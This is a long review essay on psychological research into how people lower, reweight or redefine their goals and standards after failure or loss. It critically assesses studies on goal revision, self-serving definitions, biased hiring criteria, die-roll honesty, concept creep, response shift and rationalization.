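The experiments above concern how much a goal matters. Researchers have more often studied changes in a goal's level, usually by asking people to set a target, telling them how they did and letting them set another. Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, reviewed 28 such studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure.

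Two well-known theories make different predictions about what people do after missing a goal. Control theory treats a person as something like a thermostat that acts to close the gap between a goal and the current state. Suppose a student plans to summarize 70 pages in a week, at 10 a day, and manages only 7 on the first day. She has 63 pages left and six days, so the theory predicts that she will raise her daily target to 10.5. Social cognitive theory, which the psychologist Albert Bandura developed, emphasizes self-efficacy, or belief in one's ability to do a task. It predicts that a student who falls short will lose confidence and pick an easier goal.

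Most of the evidence favors Bandura, but Theobald and colleagues note that most studies used tasks without a fixed total. A student who plans to learn 30 French words a day and learns 20 does not have to make up the missing 10 later. In an older study of tasks with a fixed total, some students who fell behind raised their next target to catch up. A shortfall can therefore raise or lower the next target, depending on whether the missed work still has to be done.

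The further people fell short or overshot, the more they changed their goals, with a correlation of 0.51. Some of this correlation may come from how the two changes are calculated. When researchers calculate the gap as performance minus the first goal, and the revision as the second goal minus the first, the first goal is part of both numbers. A student who carelessly writes down a target far above her usual one will probably miss it and then write down a more ordinary one, even if she ignores her result. If the first goal, the performance and the second goal were unrelated but varied equally, the two differences would still have a correlation of 0.5. Real people's goals are steadier than that, so this effect should be smaller. Experiments that assign the feedback at random, relative to each person's goal, avoid the problem.

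People who fell short lowered their goals mainly because their self-efficacy, or belief that they could succeed, had fallen. People who blame a failure on a lasting lack of ability tend to lower their goals, while people who are confident or strongly committed may keep them. Athletes who had not yet reached their target for the semester became more likely to lower it as the deadline approached.

This is only partly threshold lowering, because most of these studies record a person's new target and not their opinion of the old result. Kappes (2012), in *mental contrasting and the self regulation of responding to negative feedback*, describes how a loss of confidence can also make people give up sooner. People who hear that they did worse than others feel less competent and less in control of whether they succeed, and people who lose those beliefs persist less.

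This is in tension with the sour-grape effect. A student who belittles the test keeps a good opinion of her ability by thinking less of the goal, while one who lowers her target accepts the bad news about her ability and can still admire an 80 as much as before.

### When people feel secure enough to give up

If people belittle a goal to defend themselves, they should do it less when they feel secure. In *Self-Affirmation Can Enable Goal Disengagement*, Vohs, Park and Schmeichel tested what people who feel secure do after failing. They used self-affirmation, an exercise in which people write about a value important to them, such as friendship. The exercise usually makes people less defensive about unwelcome information.

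In the first of four experiments, 52 adults wrote about either their most important value or one they had ranked fifth. They then named a personal goal, such as losing weight, and imagined having to stop pursuing it. Those who had written about their top value said they would find it easier to let go, averaging 3.17 on a five-point scale against 2.85 for the others. The effect size was about *d* = 0.6, but with about 26 people per group, the true effect could be much smaller. The experiment also did not test people who had actually failed at a goal.

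The later experiments included real failures. People who had affirmed their values and then failed at a task lost motivation and did worse afterwards on the same task or a related one. In the fourth experiment they also felt less capable of reaching their goals, and this accounted for their poorer performance. Vohs and colleagues conclude that affirmation lets people take a failure to heart.

This looks more like openly giving up than like sour grapes. The affirmed participants seem to have thought "I can't do this" without needing to add that it wasn't worth doing. An experiment like Sjåstad's could test this by affirming half the participants and measuring how everyone rated both themselves and the test. If people belittle a test to protect themselves, affirmed people should belittle it less and think worse of their own ability. Finding out whether giving up in this way is good for people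 in the long run would take studies that follow them over time.

### Wanting it more, or spending more on it

Sellers rely on the opposite of sour grapes when they announce that only a few items are left. In a 1975 experiment, Worchel, Lee and Adewole found that people rated a cookie as more desirable when it came from a jar of two than from a jar of ten. Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm proposed after his work on free choice, similarly predicts that people who believe they are free to have something will want it more if it becomes forbidden or unavailable.

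In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and three colleagues, students rated several records and expected to receive one the next day. The researchers then told them that the record they had ranked third was missing from the shipment. Students who had expected to choose their own record tended to find the missing one more attractive, while students who had expected the experimenters to choose for them did not. Neither group had failed at anything, so the missing record did not reflect badly on them.

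People can also respond to a failure by investing more, which researchers call escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played an executive in charge of a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, and others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. They were then told that the chosen division had done well or badly, and they split another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million, while each of the other groups gave the chosen division about $9 million.

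Staw argued that these students wanted to prove their first decision right. Giving up on the division would have meant admitting a mistake, whereas students whose predecessor had made the first decision had no mistake to admit. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports a preregistered replication of Staw's study that only partly supported his account of personal responsibility. There is therefore better evidence that escalation after failure can happen than that it normally results from being to blame.

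People may escalate without valuing the goal more. A student playing an executive may want profits as much as before but disagree with the experimenter about how to get them. She may also have a good reason to fund a struggling division, which could need the money most.

### What decides which reaction occurs

People rarely revise a goal they don't care about. The results for Pyszczynski's small prize, the nonpartisans in 2000 and perhaps the fun quiz all fit this. But caring more does not always produce more sour grapes, because the people with the strongest achievement motivation in Sjåstad's experiments showed the least. The difference may be that partisans could do nothing about the odds, while Sjåstad's participants were about to take another test, which gave the ambitious ones a reason to stay ambitious. No experiment has varied both the importance of a goal and the chance of another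 attempt, so this explanation is a guess.

Belief in one's ability is the best-supported explanation, at least for how high people aim. After a failure, people tend to keep their target if they still think they can succeed and lower it if they no longer do. There is less evidence that this belief affects how much they value the goal, though the confidence of ambitious people would explain the exception Sjåstad found.

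Threatened pride is a poor predictor of whether people will belittle a goal or persist with it, since researchers have used it to explain both. Sjåstad and Baumeister think it makes people belittle a goal. Vohs and colleagues cite experiments, including one by Zhang and Baumeister, in which threats to self-regard made people put more into a losing course of action. What people had already invested may account for the difference. Someone can call a practice test of a few minutes unimportant and lose nothing, but a manager who calls her own project unimportant makes her earlier spending look foolish, so pressing on may protect her pride better. This fits Festinger's idea that people change whichever thought is easiest to change.

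The reason for the loss also seems to matter. When a shop or an authority takes something away, its absence doesn't reflect badly on those who wanted it, and they may want it more. When people can't get something because they did badly, wanting it reminds them of their failure, and they may want it less. A direct test would offer everyone the same prize and put it out of reach for some by a ban and for others by a low score. The experiments described here differ in their prizes, participants and measures, and any of these differences could have produced the contrast.

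## Experiments on changing what counts as success

A student can take "good at mathematics" to mean explaining ideas clearly to classmates only because the phrase is vague. Experimenters have therefore made standards vaguer or firmer and observed how people judge themselves and others. None of the main studies is known to have been retracted, but few have had a large replication, and a well-known experiment on hiring failed to replicate when its first author helped repeat it.

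### Better than average by one's own definition

In a 1977 survey of college professors, 94 percent said their work was above average. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) write that this "cannot possibly be true" and blame self-serving definitions of success. But if professors define good work differently from one another, nearly all of them could be above average by their own definitions.

Suppose professors do four unrelated things: teach, publish, supervise students and sit on committees. Each professor has an even chance of being in the top half at any one of them. If each defines good work as whichever he does best, then 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent, can truthfully say they are in the top half. The match with the survey is a coincidence, but the calculation illustrates how much the choice of definition can affect the result. On average, professors would rank at the 80th percentile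 in their best activity, compared with the 50th if everyone were judged on the same one.

In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 1989), students compared themselves with their peers on a list of traits. They rated themselves more favorably on traits that can describe many kinds of behavior, such as "sensitive" and "idealistic", than on traits with a narrower meaning, such as "thrifty" and "well-read".

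The traits "sensitive" and "thrifty" differ in more than vagueness, so the researchers also varied the number of criteria that students could use for a single trait. The more criteria students had, the more strongly they said the trait described them. In the last experiment, some students wrote down their evidence and criteria before rating themselves, and this did not change their ratings. Students who had to use someone else's list instead of choosing their own criteria rated themselves lower.

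Dunning, Perie and Story (1991), in *Self-Serving Prototypes of Social Categories*, found in six studies that people tend to treat the attributes they have as central to the categories they admire. In *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, people who called themselves dominant defined dominance mostly by its attractive side, while others stressed its unattractive side. When people were led to change their self-descriptions in a self-serving way, they tended to do it by revising what the trait meant. The student does something similar, since her description of herself improves because the word's meaning has changed. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman also reported that failing a test made people rely more on self-serving theories of what leads to success.

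These were modest experiments with students, and none was preregistered. But the tendency for people to rate themselves above average is well established. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ethan Zell and colleagues pooled 291 samples and found a large effect of about 0.78 standard deviations. The best later test of the role of vagueness is *Is Overconfidence a Motivated Bias?* (2018), by Jennifer Logg, Uriel Haran and Don Moore. In their experiments, people motivated to see themselves as having a trait rated themselves higher, but a clearer standard or a more specific definition reduced or removed this difference. They concluded that people mostly see themselves as better in their own particular ways and are less deluded than the ratings suggest.

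### Choosing the criteria after meeting the candidates

People who judge others can also decide what counts as merit after they learn about the candidate. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either streetwise, with experience of rough neighborhoods but little schooling, or well educated but not streetwise. The applicant was named Michael for some participants and Michelle for others.

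The participants changed what they thought the job required to suit Michael, though they did not think he was tougher or better educated than an identical Michelle. When Michael was streetwise, they considered that more important in a police chief, and when he was educated, they considered education more important. They did not do the same for Michelle. In terms of the student's formula, Michelle's score on each quality stayed the same while the measure shifted toward whatever Michael had.

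*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies with a similar pattern in hiring and college admissions. In one, men chose between a man and a woman for a construction job. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. Whichever advantage the man had, participants tended to pick him and give that advantage as their reason. People also inflated the qualifications of applicants from other groups when they favored those applicants. Norton and colleagues argue that justifying choices this way lets people use race or sex in a decision while looking unbiased to others and to themselves.

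These experiments cannot show whether a particular participant changed their criteria to suit an applicant. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 of 100 evaluators say education matters most when the man has more of it, and only 40 of 100 say so when the woman does. If the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, the gap of 30 must come from the applicants' sex, apart from chance. But any one of the 70 may always have thought that education mattered most. In *The Judgment Bias Task*, Axt (2018) makes a related criticism that studies in which each person makes a single choice can detect a bias in a group but are poor at measuring each person's bias. His alternative has each person judge many applicants.

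The police chief result did not replicate in a much larger experiment by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), reported in *Creative destruction in science*. The experiment combined the original materials with those of a later study by Uhlmann and Cohen, and Uhlmann was one of the researchers. Men preferred the female applicant by a small margin (*d* = 0.13), and women showed no consistent preference. The researchers had asked 194 scientists to forecast the result, and 184 expected men to discriminate against the woman.

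The applicant's sex also had no overall effect on the criteria, so men could evidently prefer a woman for the job without redefining it to suit her. Only participants who considered themselves especially objective chose criteria that favored women. That fits the idea that criteria follow preferences, though the preference has reversed since 2005. But the result comes from a subgroup defined by how its members described themselves, and Tierney and colleagues found that having taken part in similar studies also predicted a preference for women, so some participants may have guessed what the experiment was about.

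So there is now little reason to believe that people generally redefine the job of police chief in favor of men. Norton and colleagues' six studies support the broader claim about shifting criteria, but they have the same weaknesses as other small experiments of their time and no known large replication.

### Committing to the criteria first

If people redefine merit after seeing the applicants, they should find this harder once they have stated their criteria. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in their third experiment by having some evaluators rate the importance of each qualification before learning the applicant's sex. The preference for the man disappeared in this group. Many guides to fair hiring now recommend this procedure.

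Tierney and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Since they found no bias against women in the version without commitment, there would have been nothing for commitment to remove. Charles Ebersole ran a better test, studying how parents and people who expected to have children judged research on child care. Participants read about two studies that reached opposite conclusions. One had assigned children at random to home care or day care, and the other had compared children whose families were statistically similar.

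Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they saw any results, and their prior beliefs about child care then had no detectable influence on how they judged the studies. Participants who had not committed themselves in advance thought worse of the method whose results contradicted their beliefs. Because Ebersole had preregistered this prediction and the sample was large, this experiment is the strongest evidence here that fixing criteria in advance works.

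The same data count against the idea that people adjust their criteria to support what they hope is true. Some participants believed home care was better but used day care or planned to. An earlier experiment by Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross had found that such people favored whichever method made day care look harmless. In Ebersole's larger sample, they favored the method that supported their belief, even though they presumably hoped it was wrong. Parents who had already chosen a form of care were no more biased than people who only expected to, although Festinger's theory suggests the parents had more to justify.

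Someone can reasonably trust a method less because its result is surprising. Suppose a woman is 80 percent sure that home care is better than day care. She thinks a study is equally likely to be sound, and right 90 percent of the time, or worthless, and right half the time. A sound study would then have a 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 chance of reporting that day care is better, and a worthless one would have a 0.5 chance. If the study reports that day care is better, her confidence that it is sound should fall from 50 percent to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34 percent. If it reports that home care is better, her confidence should rise to about 60 percent.

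She has done nothing wrong so far, but by the same reasoning she should still adjust her opinion after committing to a method, perhaps by a little less. The influence of belief disappeared, which suggests that people who had committed also wanted to be consistent with what they had written. Committing to criteria in advance therefore prevents convenient changes but can also prevent justified ones. An employer who has promised to judge applicants by their typing speed is stuck with a bad criterion if he later learns that the job involves no typing.

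### A roll that did not count

Unlike the evaluators in the hiring experiments, who had not been told what merit was, participants in *Justified Ethicality* (Shaul Shalvi, Jason Dana and colleagues, 2011) had an explicit rule. They rolled a die under a cup, where only they could see it, and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Only the first roll counted. Some participants could roll only once, while others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair.

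The experimenters could not see anyone's roll, but they knew what honest reports should look like overall. A fair die gives a six 17 percent of the time and averages 3.5. If everyone reports the highest of three rolls, sixes turn up 1 − (5/6)³, or 42 percent, of the time, and the average is about 5. Reports from the people who rolled three times looked like the highest of three, while people who rolled once lied less.

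Money alone can't explain this, since a six paid the same in both groups and nobody could be caught. The two extra rolls gave people a high number they had actually seen. In a related test, people judged a lie less unethical when the false number had come up on a roll that did not count. Shalvi and colleagues think that people want to profit from a lie while still feeling honest, and that seeing a six on a roll that did not count helps them do that.

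This case lies somewhere between redefinition and falsification. Someone who says "I rolled a six" has reported a real event under a looser rule, much as the student reports a real skill, but the rule was clear, and under it the report is false. People who had honestly adopted the looser rule should have been willing to say, "My best roll was a six." Participants were not asked to explain their reports, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who had quietly changed the rule from people who knew they were lying and felt less bad about it. Some may also have forgotten which roll came first, but forgetting alone would not favor high numbers.

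A direct, preregistered replication by another team would help, because the important result is the difference between one roll and three, and most later research with dice has measured only how much people lie. If the result holds, the practical lesson would be easy to apply. For example, a fund manager who can see his results against several benchmarks is in a similar position to a participant with extra rolls, because he can choose the most favorable comparison.

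### A category that widens without anyone wanting it to

In all of these experiments, people seem to have a motive, whether to look capable, hire someone they like or earn more money. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, found that people also change their definitions when they have nothing to gain.

Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors that ran from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For some people, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for others the share fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. As blue dots became rare, people in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and offered them money for it. When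 the share of blue dots rose instead, participants began to call dots purple that they had earlier called blue.

The same thing happened with harder judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw a threat in faces they had earlier considered harmless. When unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected proposals they would earlier have accepted.

Such a shift would occur if people called a dot blue whenever it was bluer than the average dot they had seen recently. On a blueness scale from 0 to 100, if blue dots average 75 and purple ones 25, the cutoff is 50 when there are equal numbers of each. When only 6 percent are blue, it falls to 0.06 × 75 + 0.94 × 25 = 28, so a dot that scores 35 now counts as blue. People probably don't follow exactly this rule, and real shifts are smaller. Levari argued in a 2022 paper that the shift arises because people judge each item by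 its place among the others, and that changing the range and spread of the items can remove it.

Participants had no reason to want a dot to be blue. They also did not notice the change, unlike someone who lies about a die roll. On a single scale such as color, widening a category is the same as lowering a threshold, so the finding is relevant to the student's level as well as her measure. If she stops getting marks in the 80s, 65 may start to look like a good mark because higher marks are now rare.

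Sean Devine and colleagues (2022) reported a similar shift in judgments of bodies: when young women saw more thin bodies, they became more likely to judge other bodies as overweight. The effect therefore does not depend on colored dots, but its size is less clear outside the laboratory, where people rarely see hundreds of examples in a row.

The shift in a flattering direction in the earlier experiments does not prove that anyone wanted to be flattered. In the 1989 experiments, students given more criteria were more willing to say that even unflattering traits described them. Vanity can't explain that, but a search for examples can, because each added criterion gives students another way to qualify. A student asked whether she is generous may also think first of things she does herself, such as helping friends with their homework, build her definition from them, and so overrate herself without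 trying to.

Explanations based on motive and habit lead to different predictions in at least three situations. If a definition of success loosens because good examples have become rare, it should become stricter again when they become common, so a student with rising marks would become harder to please. Someone who only wants to feel successful has no reason to become stricter. If habit is the cause, an observer who has seen the same results but has no stake in them should also loosen the definition as much as the person being judged. Warning people or paying them to be consistent should reduce a self-serving change more than one they don't notice, although it may also fail if they have deceived themselves.

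Most of the experiments lack these comparisons. Wang and colleagues did survey observers, who judged how happy test-takers would be after a success, but the survey concerned the value of a goal, not its definition. The evidence that failure increases self-serving definitions suggests that motive plays some part. But a run of bad results might be enough to lower a person's standard without any such motive, so anyone who finds a lower standard after such a run should consider this explanation first.

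The effect of scarcity also limits how much committing in advance can help. The child care participants could remember which method they had named. Levari's participants had agreed to be consistent but had nothing to compare the dots with, and their idea of blue changed as blue dots became scarcer. Showing them a sample of the borderline color next to each new dot would probably have helped more than a promise. Similarly, a teacher who wants to grade the last essay like the first could keep a few graded essays on her desk for comparison.

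### When a modest target does not satisfy

In *Attaining Satisfaction*, Cho and Johar (2011) found that people who set a low target and met it were not always content, which suggests that people cannot always find a comfortable standard. They asked 134 students to imagine investing $5,400 in a country where portfolios returned between 6 and 20 percent a month. Each student chose a target return that would satisfy them, picked three stocks and later received a result that the experimenters had rigged to match the target almost exactly.

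Under the usual theory of customer satisfaction, someone who wanted 8 percent and got it should be as satisfied as someone who wanted 18 percent and got it. Cho and Johar expected people to compare their result with the best possible one, 20 percent, instead. The investor with 8 percent would then be 12 points short, and the one with 18 percent only 2. They gave some students just the result, reminded others of the 6 to 20 percent range, and reminded the rest of their own target. Satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 9, was as follows.

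| What students heard | Met a low target | Met a high target |
|---|---|---|
| The result only | 6.53 | 7.85 |
| The result and the possible range | 6.98 | 8.57 |
| The result and their own target | 7.46 | 7.72 |

Students who had met a low target were clearly less satisfied, unless the experimenters reminded them of that target. Those who heard only the result responded much like those who also heard the range, which fits the idea that they were already thinking of 20 percent. Their stated goal was still a satisfying return, but they were judging it by a harder standard than the one they had chosen.

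Part of this has a simpler explanation. People may like a return of 18 percent more than one of 8 percent because it is a better result, without comparing it with anything. The reminder is better evidence, because the experimenters assigned it at random. But just before students rated their satisfaction, it told them they had predicted they "would be satisfied" with that return. Some may have given a higher rating to avoid contradicting themselves.

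The analysis also used only 77 of the 134 students, about 13 in each cell of the table. Cho and Johar had tried to produce low targets by telling some students that they would invest every month, and they kept only the students whose targets matched their group. Excluding people this way can distort a comparison, as it did in Brehm's experiment, but Cho and Johar report that the results were the same when they included everyone.

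In a second experiment, 225 people solved word puzzles online after choosing how well they wanted to do compared with other players. All of them were told that they had met their target. Before hearing this, some read a passage that described human traits as fixed, and others read one that compared traits to a muscle that grows with effort. Among people who read that traits are fixed and heard only their result, average satisfaction was 3.99 for those with low targets and 6.97 for those with high ones. Among people who read the muscle passage, the averages were 5.40 and 5.89, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. When the researchers also reminded this group of the best possible score, the gap returned, with averages of 4.45 and 6.40.

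Cho and Johar's explanation is that people who expect to improve can treat the top score as a future goal and judge today's result by today's target. People who think they will never reach the top score keep measuring themselves against it. This part of the evidence is weak, since two of the key comparisons narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and neither experiment is known to have been replicated.

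This explanation does not fit easily with sour grapes. In Sjåstad's experiments, people who had done badly expected less happiness from a top score, which would make it less painful to fall short of. Cho and Johar's participants seem to have kept the top score as their standard when they thought they could not reach it. The difference may be that Sjåstad's participants heard that they had failed, while Cho and Johar's heard that they had got what they asked for. People who have failed have a reason to belittle the standard, but people who have succeeded at something easy may not feel the need, and so are left thinking they could have aimed higher.

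## Studies of people before and after their options change

Participants in the goal experiments usually learned their results within minutes, on a task they had not cared about before. Theobald and colleagues found that people lower their next target after falling short, but this does not show whether they would still accept the lower target a year later. Other researchers repeatedly question people over months or years after they have lost something central to their lives, such as their health or profession. If the researchers also have answers from before the loss, they can check what people used to want without relying on memory.

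Researchers who study people before and after a loss cannot choose who suffers it. If people who failed to become professional musicians rate music as less important than people who succeeded, failure may have lowered their opinion of music, or they may have failed because they always cared less and practiced less. Ratings from before the failure would help to settle this, but another change in the same years, such as the birth of a child, may have affected how they rate music. People also drop out of long studies, and those doing worst may be the least willing to fill in another questionnaire.

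### Letting go and starting again

Most research on unreachable goals in ordinary life is about goal disengagement, which means withdrawing effort and commitment. The usual measure comes from *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003). People read ten statements about what they do when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, and rate each from 1 (almost never true) to 5 (almost always true). Four statements are about letting go, for example how easily the person stops thinking about the goal. The other six are about taking up new goals.

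None of the ten statements is about what the old goal is worth, so the scores cannot show whether people who let go easily also devalue what they gave up. The questionnaire also measures a general tendency, which is only a rough guide to what someone did about a particular goal. Wrosch and colleagues asked 115 undergraduates to name goals they had had to give up in the past five years. The students' scores for letting go correlated at only 0.25 with how easily they said they had abandoned those goals, so the scores accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in reported ease.

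Students who gave up goals easily reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems, and so did students who readily took up new goals. The two tendencies were not reliably correlated. Someone can give up a goal without taking up another, or take up a new goal while still wanting the old one.

Many researchers have since used this questionnaire or similar ones. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell and colleagues, 2025) pooled 235 studies, and the table gives their average correlations. "Ill-being" includes depression, anxiety and stress, and "flexibility" is a general willingness to adjust one's goals to circumstances.

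| | Well-being | Ill-being | Ill-being, counting only experiments and studies over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Taking up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

A correlation of 0.26 implies that people one standard deviation above average in taking up new goals have well-being about half a standard deviation higher than people one below. The same comparison for letting go of goals gives no reliable difference in well-being, but people who let go more easily score about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on ill-being. Riddell and colleagues suggest that giving up relieves the strain of repeated failure, while satisfaction has to come from making progress on something else. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people found a small link between letting go and well-being (0.08) and a larger one for new goals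 (0.19).

Cheerfulness could explain much of this. Optimism correlated at 0.41 with taking up new goals, and optimists probably also report more satisfaction with their lives. Following people over time does not remove the problem, since someone who is hopeful at the first questionnaire will usually be hopeful at the second. Some of the questions also overlap. One of the six statements about new goals concerns convincing oneself that one has other meaningful goals, and researchers often measure well-being partly by asking whether life has a purpose. But life satisfaction, which overlaps less, had nearly the same correlation with new goals (0.25) as well-being in general did.

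Only about 36 percent of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, and the results varied widely. Riddell and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and they rate the evidence as low to moderate. People who let go of goals more easily had worse physical and social functioning (0.16), but this link was absent in the experiments and the studies that followed people over time. Riddell and colleagues think that poor health may make people give up goals, rather than the reverse.

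### What retired pastors think of their work

Viegas, Bermeitinger and Greve (2026) did ask people how much their goals mattered to them. For *Flexible Goal Adjustment Predicts Well‐Being Before and After Retirement*, they surveyed 206 Protestant pastors aged 62 to 80, 46 percent of whom had retired. They chose pastors because the work is often a calling, so retirement should block goals that matter a great deal.

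Retired pastors rated the importance of professional goals at 8.8 on average on a 15-point scale, compared with 10.4 for working pastors (*d* ≈ 0.6). The two groups rated private goals about the same, so the difference did not reflect a general loss of interest in goals among the retired pastors.

This may not be devaluation, because half of the professional score came from a question about professional development and qualifications. A retired pastor has little use for a new qualification and can say so without thinking less of the ministry. Viegas and colleagues compared different people, each at one time, so pastors who cared less about their work may have retired sooner. Age also correlated with the ratings as strongly as retirement did.

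After retiring, pastors who described themselves as flexible rated professional goals no lower than less flexible pastors did. Retired pastors who gave those goals low ratings did not report higher well-being either. Both results are surprising if devaluing a lost goal protects people, although a group of about 95 retired pastors is too small to reveal a weak effect. The flexible pastors reported higher well-being and self-esteem whether or not they had retired, so a link between flexibility and well-being is weaker evidence that people adjusted a particular goal.

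A better design would record each person's own goals and return to the same list later. *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients* comes close to this. At each of three assessments, patients listed three to ten personal goals and rated how much the illness hindered each one. But patients wrote the first list in the month after diagnosis, when they may already have dropped their most ambitious plans.

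### Response shift and the re-rated past

Seriously ill people often rate their quality of life about as highly as healthy people do, and patients whose health has clearly declined may give the same rating as before. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed a model to explain this in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*. A response shift is a change in the standards, priorities or concepts by which people rate their own lives.

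Recalibration is a change in a person's standards. A woman who once considered a sleepless night a disaster may consider it a minor nuisance after months of chemotherapy. Reprioritization is a change in what matters to her, for example if she comes to care less about her career and more about her friends. Reconceptualization is a change in what she means by "quality of life", perhaps from being fit enough to hike to being at peace with her family.

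These correspond fairly well to the three ways the mathematics student could make her 55 look better. Reprioritization can lower the weight of a goal, and reconceptualization changes the measure. Recalibration is close to lowering the threshold, but a patient may use the numbers on a scale differently without being content with less. Having learned how bad life can get, she may now reserve a rating of 1 for something much worse than before, and so rate everything else higher, while still badly wanting her old life back.

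Researchers try to detect recalibration by asking patients to rate the past again. Suppose a patient rates her life 5 out of 10 before her illness and 5 again a year after it began. Comparing the two ratings shows no change. The researcher then asks her to think back and rate her life before the illness by the standards she uses today, and she says 7. By those standards, her life has become worse by 2 points. But she also now gives a 7 to a life she once rated 5, and this 2-point rise exactly offset the decline, so her original two ratings were the same.

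The main objection is that she may misremember her old life. If her life was a 5 and still is, but she remembers it as better than it was, she will give the same three numbers. The psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people often reconstruct their past by starting from the present and applying a theory of how things change. A patient who now rates her life a 5 and assumes that illness makes life worse may conclude that her life was better than a 5 before she became ill.

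In the 1978 study *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman asked people paralyzed in accidents how happy they had been beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average answer was 4.41, while people in a comparison group rated their own past happiness at 3.32. People who later have accidents are unlikely to be that much happier than everyone else, so the victims were probably either judging happiness by a new standard or remembering their old lives too fondly. Brickman and his coauthors suspected nostalgia, but their data fit both explanations.

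A researcher could ask the patient what number she gave the first time. If she correctly remembers saying 5 but would now call that life a 7, her standard has probably changed. If she insists that she said 7, she has misremembered. A method that doesn't rely on her memory would be better still. Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004 that surveys include short descriptions of invented people for everyone to rate. Suppose that before her illness the patient gives a 4 to a man who has pain twice a week and can walk a mile, and a year later she gives the identical description a 6. Her standard has then shifted by 2 points.

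Neither method reveals much about the other two parts of response shift. To study those, a researcher would have to ask the patient, before and after, which parts of life matter most to her and what she thinks a good life includes.

### Satisfaction after disability

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people every year, so they have ratings from people who did not yet know they would become disabled and don't need to rely on memory. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British panel who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group and the severity of the disability, and recovered little in the following years.

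Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) were more hopeful. Using British panel data, they estimated that people regain 30 to 50 percent of the loss, and less when the disability is severe. Lucas also used a British panel, so the disagreement probably comes partly from the analysts' choices, such as whom to count as disabled and what course of recovery to assume.

Neither result shows whether disabled people lowered their standards. Suppose a man's satisfaction is how well his life is going minus the standard by which he judges it. Before an accident, his life is at 8 and his standard is at 5, so his satisfaction is 3. The accident lowers his life to 4 and his satisfaction to −1. Three years later, his satisfaction has risen to 1. He may have found a suitable job and an accessible apartment, which raised his life to 6, or his life may still be at 4 while his standard has dropped to 3.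 The panel records a satisfaction of 1 in both cases.

A lack of recovery is just as ambiguous. If his condition worsens and his life falls to 3 while his standard falls to 4, his satisfaction stays at −1 even though he has lowered his standard. Average satisfaction will also seem to recover if the unhappiest people stop answering the survey.

To separate these possibilities, a survey would need to record each year what the man can do and what he would consider good enough. Even then, finding that his standard had fallen would not show whether the change had harmed him, which is the question that divides Elster, Sen and their critics.

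### Days before and days after

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested whether people rationalize a new situation more once it is real. It used three dates, announced in advance, on which governments changed many people's options. Kay and colleagues had already shown that people view outcomes more favorably when they seem likely. The outcomes in Laurin's studies were practically certain both before and after each date, so any change in attitude should come from the outcome taking effect.

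Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes two before-and-after comparisons by Laurin. She surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before the city banned plastic water bottles in 2014, and 50 in the following week. Those surveyed after the ban viewed it more favorably. In Ontario in 2015, she surveyed 127 smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and another 121 smokers two days after it. The second group recalled having smoked less in those places.

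For the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, again just before Donald Trump's inauguration in January, and once more in the three days after it. People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him after the inauguration as to become more negative. This ratio alone is not enough to work out how many people changed their minds. For example, the ratio would be the same if 26 out of every 100 people became more positive, 14 became more negative and 60 stayed the same.

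In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin describes this as "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better". The short interval is the best reason to believe her, because people can learn little about a policy in a few days. She also found the improvement among people who said they had learned nothing new about Trump and disapproved of his performance at the inauguration.

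The Trump study is the strongest of the three because it followed the same people. The Ontario surveys reached different smokers, and those who had smoked most on patios may have been too annoyed to answer the second one. The San Francisco samples were small, giving only a little better than an even chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5. None of the three studies had a comparison group whose rules stayed the same. The Ontario study, for example, could have asked smokers in a neighboring province the same questions on the same days.

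If the Ontario result is right, it strengthens the main objection to re-rating the past. The ban could not change what the smokers had done before it, yet their memories of what they had done seem to have shifted within days, in the direction that made the new rule easier to bear. A patient looking back over a year of illness has had much longer to revise her memories.

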